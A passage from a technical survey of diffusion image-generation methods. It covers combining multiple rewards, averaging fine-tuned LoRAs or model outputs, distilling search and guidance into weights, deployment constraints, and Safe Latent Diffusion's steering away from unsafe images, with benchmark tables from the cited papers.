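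where $|\Delta t|$ is the length of the step. Particles lose weight wherever the models disagree. In the example, the models pull the either-or image in opposite directions and the all-or-nothing image in the same direction, so resampling favours the all-or-nothing image. The formula uses only gradients that the sampler already has, so it needs no extra network passes. The result approaches the target as the number of particles grows, provided that the models' gradients are exact.

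Skreta and colleagues derived such weights for products, geometric averages and powers of distributions. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extended the correction to almost any function of several models' densities, with an optional reward tilt. One of their targets is $p_1/(1 + 100\,p_2)$, which favours images likely under the first model and unlikely under the second. When they tested it with a first model trained on handwritten 1s and 6s and a second trained on 1s and 7s, the 6s received the highest weights.

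This generality requires more computation. The sampler has to track each model's density along every path, and the reward version runs each particle to a finished image from about 50 points along its path to see what it would produce. The log-weights also differed by thousands, so nearly all the weight went to one model's particles. Mattar and Freedman tested only two-dimensional Gaussians and 28-by-28-pixel digits, and they leave open the problem of extreme weights in larger images.

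### Scores on different scales

A weighted sum also requires scores with comparable spreads. Ma and colleagues raised CLIPScore by 0.11 when they used it to choose among 96 images, and ImageReward by 0.61 when they chose by that score instead. In an unweighted sum of the two, ImageReward would usually determine which image is chosen.

One remedy is to rescale the rewards. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) stretched the scores from the aesthetic scorer VILA from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −2 to 2, similar to ImageReward's. For reward guidance, they also scaled the two gradients to the same length before averaging them, so that the scorer with the steeper gradient would not dominate.

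Averaging ranks, as Ma and colleagues did with three scorers, avoids the problem of scale. It achieved about half the gain in aesthetic score and CLIPScore that searching for each score alone did, and about 70% of the gain in ImageReward. Ranks need no tuning, but a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. An image's rank also depends on the other candidates, so rank averaging doesn't define a fixed reward or a tilted distribution to target. This makes it more suitable for best-of-N than for particle methods or training.

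### Training on a mixture

The simplest way to fine-tune on several rewards is to combine them before training. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained a DiffusionNFT model on five rewards. The developer has to choose each reward's weight in advance, and training can favor the rewards that are easiest to raise over the others.

An alternative is to train one LoRA per reward and average the add-ons afterwards, a method called Rewarded Soup. The mixed model has the weights

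$$W + w_1 B_1 A_1 + w_2 B_2 A_2$$

and generates images as fast as the base model. Clark and colleagues also combined LoRAs trained with DRaFT in this way.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, compared these approaches on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using Flow-GRPO with the GenEval check, PickScore and text recognition as rewards. Their own method trains a LoRA for each reward, merges the average of these LoRAs into the model, and repeats the process from the merged model.

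| Model | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| Trained on GenEval only | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| Trained on PickScore only | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
| Trained on text only | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| Joint training, one reward per prompt | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |
| Joint training, PickScore added to all prompts | 0.67 | 21.83 | 0.641 |
| LoRAs averaged once, equal weights | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
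| MapReduce LoRA, four rounds | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |

Joint training with one reward per prompt nearly matched the specialists on GenEval and text but achieved only 18% of the possible gain in PickScore. Chen and colleagues tried ten ratios of the three prompt sets, and PickScore improved little under any of them. Adding PickScore to the reward for every prompt prevented almost all learning on this model. The same recipe worked on FLUX.1-dev, where it reached 0.88 on GenEval and 0.952 on text. The results of joint training can therefore depend on the model.

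Averaging once did little better than choosing one of the three specialists at random for each image, which would give average scores of about 0.79, 22.34 and 0.77. With the same total number of training steps, ten rounds of averaging beat one round by 12% on GenEval and 11% on text, and beat four rounds by about 1% or less. MapReduce LoRA still reached only half the specialist's gain in PickScore.

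### Averaging outputs instead of weights

Diffusion Blend, the method of Cheng and colleagues, runs every fine-tuned model at each denoising step and averages their outputs:

$$v_{\text{blend}} = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x_t;\, t, c)$$

This is the shortcut described above, without the particle weights. Cheng and colleagues justify it by replacing the soft value with the expected reward and prove a bound on the resulting error. The error is small late in denoising and when the noisy image already reveals the final reward. It can be large when the KL penalty is very weak.

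Blending two models doubles the number of network passes. An alternative avoids the extra passes by picking one LoRA at random for each step, choosing LoRA $i$ with probability $w_i$. Cheng and colleagues prove that this gives the same distribution of images as blending as the step size approaches zero, if the sampler adds fresh noise.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on ImageReward and VILA separately, using 25 prompts about colours, and the resulting models were tested on 1,000 similar prompts. For reference, a new model was also trained on each mixture of the two rewards. The search method, CoDe, generates 20 candidates at intervals during denoising and continues from the most promising one. The table shows how much each method raised the weighted sum of the two rewards above the base model's, with ImageReward's weight listed first.

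| Method | 20:80 | 50:50 | 80:20 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for the mixture | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 5.5 |
| Outputs averaged | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 11.1 |
| One LoRA at random per step | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| Weights averaged | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 5.5 |
| Search (CoDe) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 185 |
| Reward guidance | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 122 |

Averaging outputs achieved 92% to 100% of the gain from training for the mixture, while averaging weights achieved as little as a quarter. These totals don't show some differences in balance between the rewards. At 20:80, the blended model matched the reference on VILA but scored only 0.05 against the reference's 0.24 on ImageReward, the reward with the smaller weight.

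The advantage of averaging outputs over averaging model weights grew with the number of rewards. When Cheng and colleagues weighted the rewards equally and averaged outputs, the average gain per reward fell only from 0.46 with two rewards to 0.41 with four. When they averaged model weights instead, it fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

The difference probably arises because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. For small changes to the weights, the output is nearly linear, so the two kinds of averaging give nearly the same result, but after long training they can diverge. This may also be why MapReduce LoRA benefits from merging after shorter stretches of training.

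In a broader test on 700 GenEval-style prompts, the 50:50 gains were 0.42 for averaging outputs, 0.18 for averaging weights, 0.15 for search and 0.08 for guidance. Both tests measured only the rewards used in training or steering, so they can't show whether any method exploited flaws in the scorers.

### Changing the strength after training

The same averaging can mix a fine-tuned model with its own base model. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, call this reinforcement learning guidance:

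$$v_{\text{guided}} = (1-\rho)\,v_{\text{base}} + \rho\,v_{\text{RL}}$$

A strength of $\rho = 0$ gives the base model and $\rho = 1$ the fine-tuned one. Values above 1 exaggerate what training changed, just as classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. If the fine-tuned model has reached the tilted distribution, the corresponding target is

$$p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\rho}\,\big(p_{\text{base}}\,e^{\lambda r}\big)^{\rho} = p_{\text{base}}\,e^{\rho\lambda r}$$

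apart from a constant. Changing $\rho$ therefore acts like retraining with $\rho\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, or with the KL coefficient divided by $\rho$.

This equivalence depends on two assumptions that rarely hold exactly. First, the fine-tuned model must have reached the tilted distribution, but Jin and colleagues note that GRPO's optimum has a different form. Second, sampling with the averaged velocities must produce the product of the two distributions, but as shown above, this requires particle weights. In a one-dimensional test with a mild tilt, the samples closely followed the predicted distributions. For image generators, the formula is better treated as a rough guide to what the slider does.

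With a Flow-GRPO model trained on text recognition, the slider traded accuracy against beauty:

| Strength $\rho$ | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

On GenEval, accuracy rose from 93.2% at $\rho = 1$ to 94.4% at 1.4 and then levelled off. Raising $\rho$ too far can reduce the gain. For a model trained to make images that compress poorly, the measured compression ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.43 at $\rho = 1.6$ but fell to 1.37 at $\rho = 3$.

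Each step runs both models, so an image takes twice as much computation. The same computation could produce two images from the fine-tuned model to choose between. Scaling the LoRA gives a similar slider without the second pass, but it changes the weights rather than averaging the outputs.

### A new reward, a slider or a conflict

A search can use a new reward immediately. With output averaging, the developer trains one more LoRA and leaves the others unchanged. Cheng and colleagues needed about 96,000 generated images to train one LoRA on their small prompt set. With joint training, the developer has to repeat the training with the new mixture of rewards. MapReduce LoRA also needs new rounds of training, and with five rewards instead of three it took 1.66 times as many steps to reach similar scores.

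Best-of-N can respond immediately to a slider that changes the balance between rewards, because new weights only re-rank candidates that the service has already generated and scored. But the picture may jump to a completely different candidate, and the best compromise can only be one of the images already made. Averaging outputs changes the picture more smoothly from the same seed, but every new setting requires generating another image.

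Among the trained options, MapReduce LoRA takes the least compute to adjust the balance between rewards, because the developer can reweight the LoRAs from the last round before merging them. After three rounds, putting all the weight on PickScore gave a PickScore of 23.24 and a GenEval score of 0.82, while an even split gave 22.77 and 0.91. Chen and colleagues also trained special words that a user can append to a prompt to favour one reward. On the base model, the GenEval word raised the GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.76. These words need no extra passes, but they were unstable on FLUX.1-dev.

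Search is less likely to find a suitable image as the number of rewards grows, even when they are independent. Suppose the user wants an image in the base model's top tenth on every score. With independent scores, best-of-16 has an 81% chance of including one for a single score, 15% for two and under 2% for three. If the scores conflict, the chances are lower still.

Cheng and colleagues tested two conflicting rewards, one for small JPEG files, which favours smooth images, and VILA, which favours fine detail. A model trained only for small files scored 1.52 on compressibility and −0.40 on VILA. With the two rewards weighted equally, averaging outputs scored 1.00 on compressibility and 0.18 on VILA, averaging model weights scored 0.30 and 0.02, and search scored 0.22 and 0.03.

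A weighted sum may also be the wrong goal, since a high score for attractiveness can make up for a missing object. A user who insists on correctness can have a search discard every image that fails a correctness check, then choose the most attractive of the rest. Averaging the outputs of fine-tuned models can't enforce this rule, because it only produces weighted compromises between the rewards.

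## Can the gains of search be trained into the model?

Training can capture about half the gain from searching over starting noise, and generating each image then takes barely longer than ordinary sampling. Researchers call this approach amortisation because the developer does the search computation once, during training, and all later images benefit from it. Classifier-free guidance is easier to train into a model because it is a fixed calculation at every step, and many released models already have it in their weights.

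The simplest way to train the gains of search into a model is to generate many images, keep the ones that pass a check, and train on them, as Xie and colleagues did with SANA. Other methods train a network to predict the result of a search, or alternate between searching and training.

### A network that improves the starting noise

ReNO runs up to 50 iterations to improve the starting noise for one picture. Eyring and colleagues trained a network, called a Noise Hypernetwork, to do this in a single pass. It takes the noise $z$ and the prompt and outputs a shift $f(z)$. A frozen step-distilled generator $g$ then makes the image from $z + f(z)$. The network is a copy of the generator with a LoRA, so the GPU has to hold the base weights only once. The shift starts at zero, so training begins from the generator's ordinary images.

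Training minimises the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 \;-\; r\big(g(z + f(z))\big)$$

with $\lambda$ absorbed into the reward. It needs prompts, random noise and a differentiable reward, but no example images.

The first term approximates the KL divergence of the shifted noise from the usual Gaussian. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, the exact divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(J) - \log\lvert\det(I + J)\rvert\Big]$$

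The last two terms describe how the network stretches or squeezes the space of noises. They cancel exactly if every noise gets the same shift, and nearly cancel if the shift changes slowly from one noise to the next. Because the generator is frozen, limiting this divergence also limits the drift in image space, by the data processing inequality.

This guarantee applies to the exact divergence, and the approximation can be poor. For an array of $d$ values, Eyring and colleagues prove that the error is at most $d\,(-\log(1-L) - L)$, where $L < 1$ limits how fast the shift can change with the noise. With 10,000 values, the bound is 0.5 nats for $L = 0.01$ but 54 nats for $L = 0.1$, and training doesn't enforce any limit on $L$. The penalty also underestimates the divergence when the network squeezes noises together. If the network shrinks all noise slightly towards zero, the penalty is only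 about half of the true divergence.

Training a noise network can raise a reward with less damage to the images than fine-tuning the generator directly. Eyring and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude reward, the redness of the image, measured as its red channel minus the average of green and blue. They trained SANA-Sprint on 30 prompts, once with a noise network and once by fine-tuning a LoRA on the generator, and tested both on a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. At the same learning rate, direct fine-tuning soon produced pure red images, so they reduced its rate to a tenth. Even then, the fine-tuned model's ImageReward score fell as redness rose. The noise network made the images redder without a large drop in ImageReward. Some of this protection comes from the frozen generator, which rarely turns plausible noise into a pure red image.

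### How much of the gain remains

The reward in the main test combined the four scorers that ReNO uses: ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore. Best-of-50 and ReNO used the same reward. The table shows GenEval results for one-step SANA-Sprint.

| | Base model | Noise network | Best-of-50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15 | 30 |
| Two objects | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
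| Counting | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Colours | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Attribute binding | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Overall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The noise network achieved 45% of ReNO's overall gain in a hundredth of the time. It nearly matched best-of-50 on counting and position, but achieved only a quarter of ReNO's gain on attribute binding and none of it on colours. It raised the score from 0.49 to 0.57 on SD-Turbo (57% of ReNO's gain) and from 0.68 to 0.72 on FLUX.1-schnell (50%). Using the extra network pass for a second denoising step instead would help less, raising SANA-Sprint's score only to 0.72.

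Training used about 70,000 prompts for about 25 rounds, or 1.75 million generated images. ReNO runs 50 iterations per picture, so it would generate that many images in making 35,000 pictures. Each training image takes roughly twice as much computation, because both the noise network and the generator have to run, so training should break even with ReNO after about 70,000 pictures. But the noise network's pictures are less accurate than ReNO's, and a smaller best-of-N might match them with much less computation than ReNO uses.

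Images from different seeds also became more alike. Across 50 images for each GenEval prompt, the average DINOv2 similarity rose from 0.780 to 0.825. If distance is one minus similarity, the average distance fell by about 20%. LPIPS, which also measures the difference between images, fell only from 0.608 to 0.592.

### Fine-tuning a distilled model directly

Direct LoRA fine-tuning with the same four scorers lowered SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67. With four denoising steps, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.62, while the noise network raised it to 0.77. Eyring and colleagues tried LoRAs of four sizes, and none of the fine-tuned models reached the base model's score. They attribute the failure to reward hacking. The KL divergence between the images of two one-step generators is impractical to compute, so direct fine-tuning lacks the penalty that restrains the noise network.

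The comparison therefore changes both which part of the system learns and whether there is a penalty. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited the noise network better.

More recent work shows that training a distilled model directly can succeed. *MEND* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Z-Image-Turbo, which makes an image in nine steps. Training on HPSv2.1 raised the held-out HPSv3 score from 6.27 to 9.53 and ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.20, with no change in CLIPScore. Training on PickScore also improved the held-out preference scores but lowered CLIPScore slightly. Diversity fell by about a quarter in both runs. These results don't contradict the failure on SANA-Sprint, because nine steps give reinforcement learning more to adjust than one, and *MEND* measured preference, while GenEval measures correctness. But they do show that the failure doesn't apply to all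 distilled models.

### Searching and training in turns

A single search finds only what the current model can reach. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* therefore alternates between search and training, in a method called DAV. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Start from random noise and generate several candidates for the next noisy image, using reward guidance if the reward has a gradient.
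2. Weight the candidates by their estimated reward, correct for the guidance, and pick one at random in proportion to its weight.
3. Repeat until the image is finished, and record the whole denoising path.
4. Train the model to make every step on the recorded paths more likely.

The next search starts from the updated model. If $p_k$ is the model after $k$ cycles and $\hat{x}_0$ its estimate of the clean image, the search aims at

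$$p_k(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; \exp\!\big(\lambda\,\gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1}))\big)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is less than 1 and $t$ counts down to zero, so the reward has little influence early in denoising, when the clean estimate is unreliable.

The training step minimises the KL divergence from the search's distribution to the model's. This order, the reverse of the usual one in reinforcement learning, heavily penalises the model for leaving out any kind of image the search found. Training should therefore preserve more variety, provided the search finds varied images.

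Repeating the cycle also strengthens the tilt. If every search and training step were exact and there were no discount, $k$ cycles would produce a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{k\lambda r}$. The number of cycles thus determines how far the model moves from the original. A variant called DAV-KL adds a penalty for moving away from it.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, with the aesthetic score as the reward. TDPO is a reinforcement learning method designed to limit overoptimisation, and DAS is the tempered particle method of Kim and colleagues. For DDPO and DRaFT, the table uses the last checkpoint before each collapsed. Variety is the average LPIPS distance between images.

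| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | Variety | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Base model with DAS search | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL with search | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

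DAV reached a higher target score than reinforcement learning or backpropagation and avoided the drop in ImageReward that those methods showed. Sampling once from the DAV model, without search, also gave a higher target score than searching the base model with DAS, though the images were less varied. The differences in ImageReward are uncertain, because the score for DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, had a standard deviation of 1.01 over three training runs.

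Both the search and the repetition were necessary. The aesthetic score didn't rise when the researchers always searched the original model instead of the updated one, or when they dropped the search and only reweighted the model's own samples. The drawback is that every training cycle includes a full search. The prompts were very simple, and an aesthetic score doesn't test whether DAV could teach a model to count or place objects.

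### Making the particle weights equal

A particle method needs several samples because its proposals are imperfect. The weights correct for this, and the more they vary, the more particles the method wastes. Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, turn this into a training objective. For one denoising step, the logarithm of a particle's weight is

$$\log w = \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} + \lambda\, r(x_{t-1})$$

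and their method, variance minimisation policy optimisation (VMPO), trains $p_\theta$ to minimise the variance of this quantity. The variance is zero only when the model has reached the tilted distribution, at which point one sample is as good as many.

The example of a base model that is right 30% of the time, with $\lambda = 2$, shows why. Before training, the log-weight is 2 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one. Once the model matches the tilted distribution, it is right 76% of the time and both log-weights are 1.07.

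If the training samples come from the current model, the gradient of this loss equals that of the usual KL objective, and the update closely resembles GRPO. In practice, VMPO differs by training a small network to predict the average log-weight, which reduces the noise from estimating it on a few samples. VMPO also needs rewards for unfinished images. One version, VMPO-Diff, uses the change in reward from step to step, and the other, VMPO-R2G, uses the reward still to come.

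Ou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and generated ten images for each of 100 test prompts.

| Model | HPSv2 (target) | ImageReward | CLIPScore | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.237 | 0.03 | 0.272 | 0.44 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.34 | 0.265 | 0.32 |
| VMPO-R2G | 0.272 | 0.34 | 0.271 | 0.37 |
| VMPO-Diff | 0.282 | 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.29 |

VMPO-R2G did slightly better than GRPO on the target and kept more variety. VMPO-Diff had the highest reward but the lowest variety and CLIPScore. Ou and colleagues conclude that both VMPO and GRPO are prone to reward hacking. Deriving the loss from particle weights doesn't protect against a flawed reward, because the target is still the same tilted distribution.

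### Guidance in a single pass

Amortisation has worked best for classifier-free guidance. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, trained a student to do in one pass what ordinary guidance does in two. Written for velocities, the loss is

$$\big\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_t;\, t, c, \omega) - v_{\text{guided}}(x_t;\, t, c, \omega)\big\rVert^2$$

where $v_{\text{guided}}$ is the teacher's output with guidance of strength $\omega$. Training draws $\omega$ at random from a range, and the student receives it as an input. Users can therefore still adjust the strength afterwards. For Stable Diffusion, this stage took 3,000 updates.

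A second stage reduces the number of steps by training the student to cover two of its teacher's steps in one. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. An image sampled in 40 steps, which takes 80 function evaluations with ordinary guidance, would take 40 after the first stage and five after three rounds of the second.

On small ImageNet images with mild guidance, the student reached an FID of 2.05 in eight steps, compared with 2.36 for a teacher using 1,024 steps of two network passes each. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The student therefore did no worse by this measure with 1/256 of the network passes. The noise network has a harder task because it must predict in one pass the result of 50 rounds of optimisation, while a guidance student only has to copy the output of two passes.

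Current models use the same idea. *Seed3D 2.0* (2026), a generator of 3D objects, follows the two stages almost exactly. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) removes guidance and most steps together, cutting the number of function evaluations per image from 100 to eight. It uses distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains the student to produce finished images that resemble the teacher's.

*Decoupled DMD* (2025) split that training signal into two parts and found that few-step generation depends mainly on the guidance part. The other part, matching the distribution, mainly keeps training stable and prevents artifacts. *Z-Image* (2025) combined this method with reward training to produce Z-Image-Turbo, and reports that the model's eight-step images often look better than those of its 100-step teacher. A released model of this kind therefore contains the results of guidance and reward fine-tuning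 before any user steers it.

### Search inside reinforcement learning

Search can also supply better examples for reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO learns nothing from a group of images that all fail. If the model is right 3% of the time, a group of eight has a 22% chance of containing at least one correct image, and a group of 16 has a 39% chance. Rawal and colleagues rely on this higher chance in the modified Flow-GRPO described earlier, which trains on eight of 16 quick drafts.

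Rawal and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the eight, and favouring good drafts worked best, probably because hard prompts produce many failures and few successes. The drafts had to be more faithful than those for ordinary search, since training also needs accurate step probabilities, so they kept every layer and every denoising step and saved time only by extrapolating some layer outputs. They also doubled the weight of the KL penalty, because the selected images no longer represent the model's usual output. The tenfold reduction in training steps comes from one comparison on one base model, and the different penalty may account for part of it.

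### Hard prompts, new rewards and lost controls

A search can continue until it finds a good image, but a noise network makes only one correction, however hard the prompt is. Using fewer steps has a similar drawback. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) compressed the eight-step Z-Image-Turbo into a two-step model, which came close to its teacher overall but was less reliable on dense text, secondary objects and complex scenes.

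Users can recover some of this flexibility by running search on the trained model. In the DAV experiment, search raised the trained model's aesthetic score from 8.04 to 9.18, though its ImageReward score didn't improve. A service could use single samples for most prompts and reserve search for those that fail a check.

Changing the reward is harder, because Eyring and colleagues trained their noise network for one fixed mixture of four scorers, and a new mixture requires new training. The network is at least easy to remove or replace, since the generator stays unchanged. In principle, a noise network could take the weight given to each scorer as an input, just as the student model of Meng and colleagues takes the guidance strength, but the developer would still have to choose the scorers before training.

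Training guidance into the weights can also remove controls that other methods need. *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (2026) points out that such models no longer produce a separate output without the prompt, so methods that adjust the balance between the outputs with and without it stop working. Negative prompts, which list things to keep out of a picture, normally depend on that separate output too. *PP-CFG* (2026) restores both adjustable guidance and negative prompts in few-step models by processing the prompt and negative prompt separately and combining their effects inside the network. In a test of removing unwanted elements, its few-step models succeeded more often than their slower teachers.

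Some developers avoid the choice by releasing two versions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) comes as a base model for fine-tuning and a step-distilled model for fast generation.

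## Where can each method be deployed, and can its safety effect be removed?

A developer that runs its own service can use any steering or fine-tuning method, while a customer with only an API can do little more than rewrite prompts and choose among finished images. Fine-tuned models suit phones and real-time applications, which have little time or memory for search. In public technical reports from 2025 and 2026, developers fine-tuned their models on rewards and used extra inference mainly to rewrite prompts. Steering and fine-tuning can both make unsafe images much rarer, but neither protects reliably once the weights are public.

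### Four settings

| Setting | Steering | Reward fine-tuning | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service run by the developer | any method | any method | time and compute per request |
| Customer with only an API | best-of-N, prompt rewriting | only if the provider offers it | no weights or sampler, price per image |
| Open-weight model | any method | any method, often as a LoRA | GPU memory |
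| Phone or real-time application | a few candidates at most | done beforehand by the developer | latency, memory, battery |

In a closed service, speed is the main constraint. *Seedream 4.0* (2025), the report on ByteDance's image service, gives an inference time of up to 1.4 seconds for a 2K image. Best-of-16 would take about 22 seconds on the same hardware, and keeping the wait at 1.4 seconds would require sixteen times the hardware.

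An API customer can't intervene during denoising or obtain gradients, which rules out particle methods, reward guidance and noise optimisation. Best-of-N still works, but the customer pays for every candidate. In late 2025, Z-Image-Turbo cost $5 per 1,000 images, according to *Z-Image*, so best-of-16 would raise the price of a prompt from half a cent to 8 cents. The customer also has to run the picker or pay for one.

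Rewriting the prompt requires generating only one image. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter language model to expand short requests into detailed visual designs. This raised Qwen-Image-2.1's overall benchmark score from 54.4 to 61.5 without changing the generator. The score for creative generation rose most, from 54.5 to 70.1, while the score for matching the request rose from 54.6 to 62.3.

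Anyone with enough memory can apply every method to an open-weight model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Z-Image's 6 billion parameters take 12 GB and FLUX.2-dev's 32 billion take 64 GB. HunyuanImage 3.0 computes with only 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, but all 80 billion still take 160 GB. An 8-billion-parameter picker adds 16 GB, and fine-tuning needs more memory for gradients.

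On a phone, the model that picks the best image can take more space than the generator. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Z-Image would take 3 GB and the picker 4 GB. Seedream 4.0 already uses a mixture of four-bit and eight-bit weights. A developer who ships a fine-tuned model doesn't have to include the reward model, which is needed only during training. Search can also be too slow. An application that must respond within 0.3 seconds could run SANA-Sprint with a noise network, but not the 15-second best-of-N search that Eyring and colleagues timed.

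### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten describe a reinforcement learning stage, usually combining DPO and GRPO. The table lists eight of the models.

| Model | Preference or reward training |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Flow-GRPO |
| Z-Image | DPO, then GRPO |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | MixGRPO and SRPO |
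| LongCat-Image | DPO and MPO |
| Wan-Image | Dense GRPO and ReFMA |
| FireRed-Image-Edit 1.0 | DiffusionNFT |
| JoyAI-Image | DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO |
| Seedream 4.0 | human feedback, algorithm not named |

The survey classes MixGRPO, SRPO, MPO and Dense GRPO as variants of GRPO. ReFMA builds the reward into the flow-matching loss.

None of the ten reports comes from OpenAI or Google, so the survey can't show how those companies train their image models. It notes that developers of leading closed systems often don't even disclose model size. ByteDance discloses somewhat more. The training section of *Seedream 4.0* mentions alignment with human feedback but doesn't describe the reward or measure its effect separately.

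Z-Image matched the algorithm to the kind of reward. It used DPO for text rendering and counting, where a vision-language model could label one image right and another wrong, and people then cleaned the labels. DPO training began with single words and small numbers of objects, then moved on to harder prompts. Z-Image then used GRPO with a combined reward for realism, beauty and following instructions.

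Xu, Gao and colleagues describe a larger pipeline in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026). They trained one copy of the model to generate images and another to edit them, each with its own rewards, and then distilled both into one student model. For each task, the student generates its own denoising paths and learns to match the velocities predicted by that task's teacher. The distillation stage needs no reward model, and the final model avoids the extra passes that output averaging requires.

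In public arenas, where people choose between images from two unnamed models, the resulting model scored 78 Elo points higher than its base model for generation and 93 points higher for editing. By the Elo formula, it should win about 61% and 63% of comparisons between the two. These gains are moderate, but they come from human votes rather than from the scorers used in training.

Xu and colleagues also found that using classifier-free guidance both to generate images and in the training loss eventually made the images collapse. When they used it in neither, the model gradually lost artistic styles and world knowledge. They therefore used guidance only to generate the images. Their evidence for this choice is a set of example pictures.

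Smaller projects use a similar process. *Lens* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with 8,406 varied prompts to reduce visual artifacts, and also distilled the model into a faster version.

Several developers also use extra inference before generation starts. Seedream 4.0 has a vision-language model that rewrites the prompt, chooses the picture's proportions and uses more reasoning for complex requests. The 1.4-second figure doesn't include this step. Z-Image has a similar helper model because its small generator has limited world knowledge. Given the coordinates of West Lake, the helper can identify the place and describe the scene. Without this step, the generator writes the coordinates on the picture.

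According to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), developers used reward training on the system's prompt rewriter, a 9-billion-parameter language model. They sent its rewritten prompts to a frozen image generator, scored the resulting images, and used GRPO to update only the rewriter's weights.

The same developers sort the model's failures by cause. For missing knowledge, they collect more training data. If the model has the ability but misreads the request, they improve the rewriter. If its outputs are poorly aligned with what users want, they use reinforcement learning.

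The method sections of the Seedream and Qwen reports don't mention generating several candidates for an ordinary request or checking the finished image, though the services may do either. Research systems already do, and the survey describes one, GEMS, which plans an image, checks the result and refines it.

### Steering away from unsafe content

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) uses the generator's own knowledge of unsafe content to avoid it. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, wrote a short list of unwanted concepts, such as violence and nudity, and gave it to the network as an additional prompt. At each denoising step, the network makes three predictions: one with the user's prompt, one with the unsafe list and one with neither. In the notation used for classifier-free guidance, the sampler combines them as

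$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{without}} + \omega\big[(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}) - \mu\,(v_{\text{unsafe}} - v_{\text{without}})\big]$$

The factor $\mu$ differs for each value in the noisy image. It is zero where the user's prompt already leads far enough away from the unsafe prediction, so that the correction changes the image as little as possible. In most settings, the correction starts only after several steps, to preserve the layout. The third prediction raises the number of function evaluations by half, from 80 to 120 for a 40-step image.

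To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate images. They generated ten images per prompt and used two automatic classifiers to flag violence, sexual content, self-harm and other inappropriate content. They used FID to measure the method's effect on harmless prompts.

| SLD setting | Inappropriate images | FID (lower is better) |
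|---|---|---|
| Off | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The classifiers wrongly flag roughly 9% of images as unsafe, so the maximum setting may leave fewer unsafe images than the table shows. An ordinary negative prompt with the same list reduced the rate to 18%, about as much as the medium setting did.

FID worsened by 30% at the maximum setting, but people judged the SLD image as good as or better than the original in about 64% of comparisons for quality and 61% for matching the prompt. Because ties count in SLD's favour, these figures are evidence against a large loss of quality but don't show an improvement.

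### Training negative guidance into the weights

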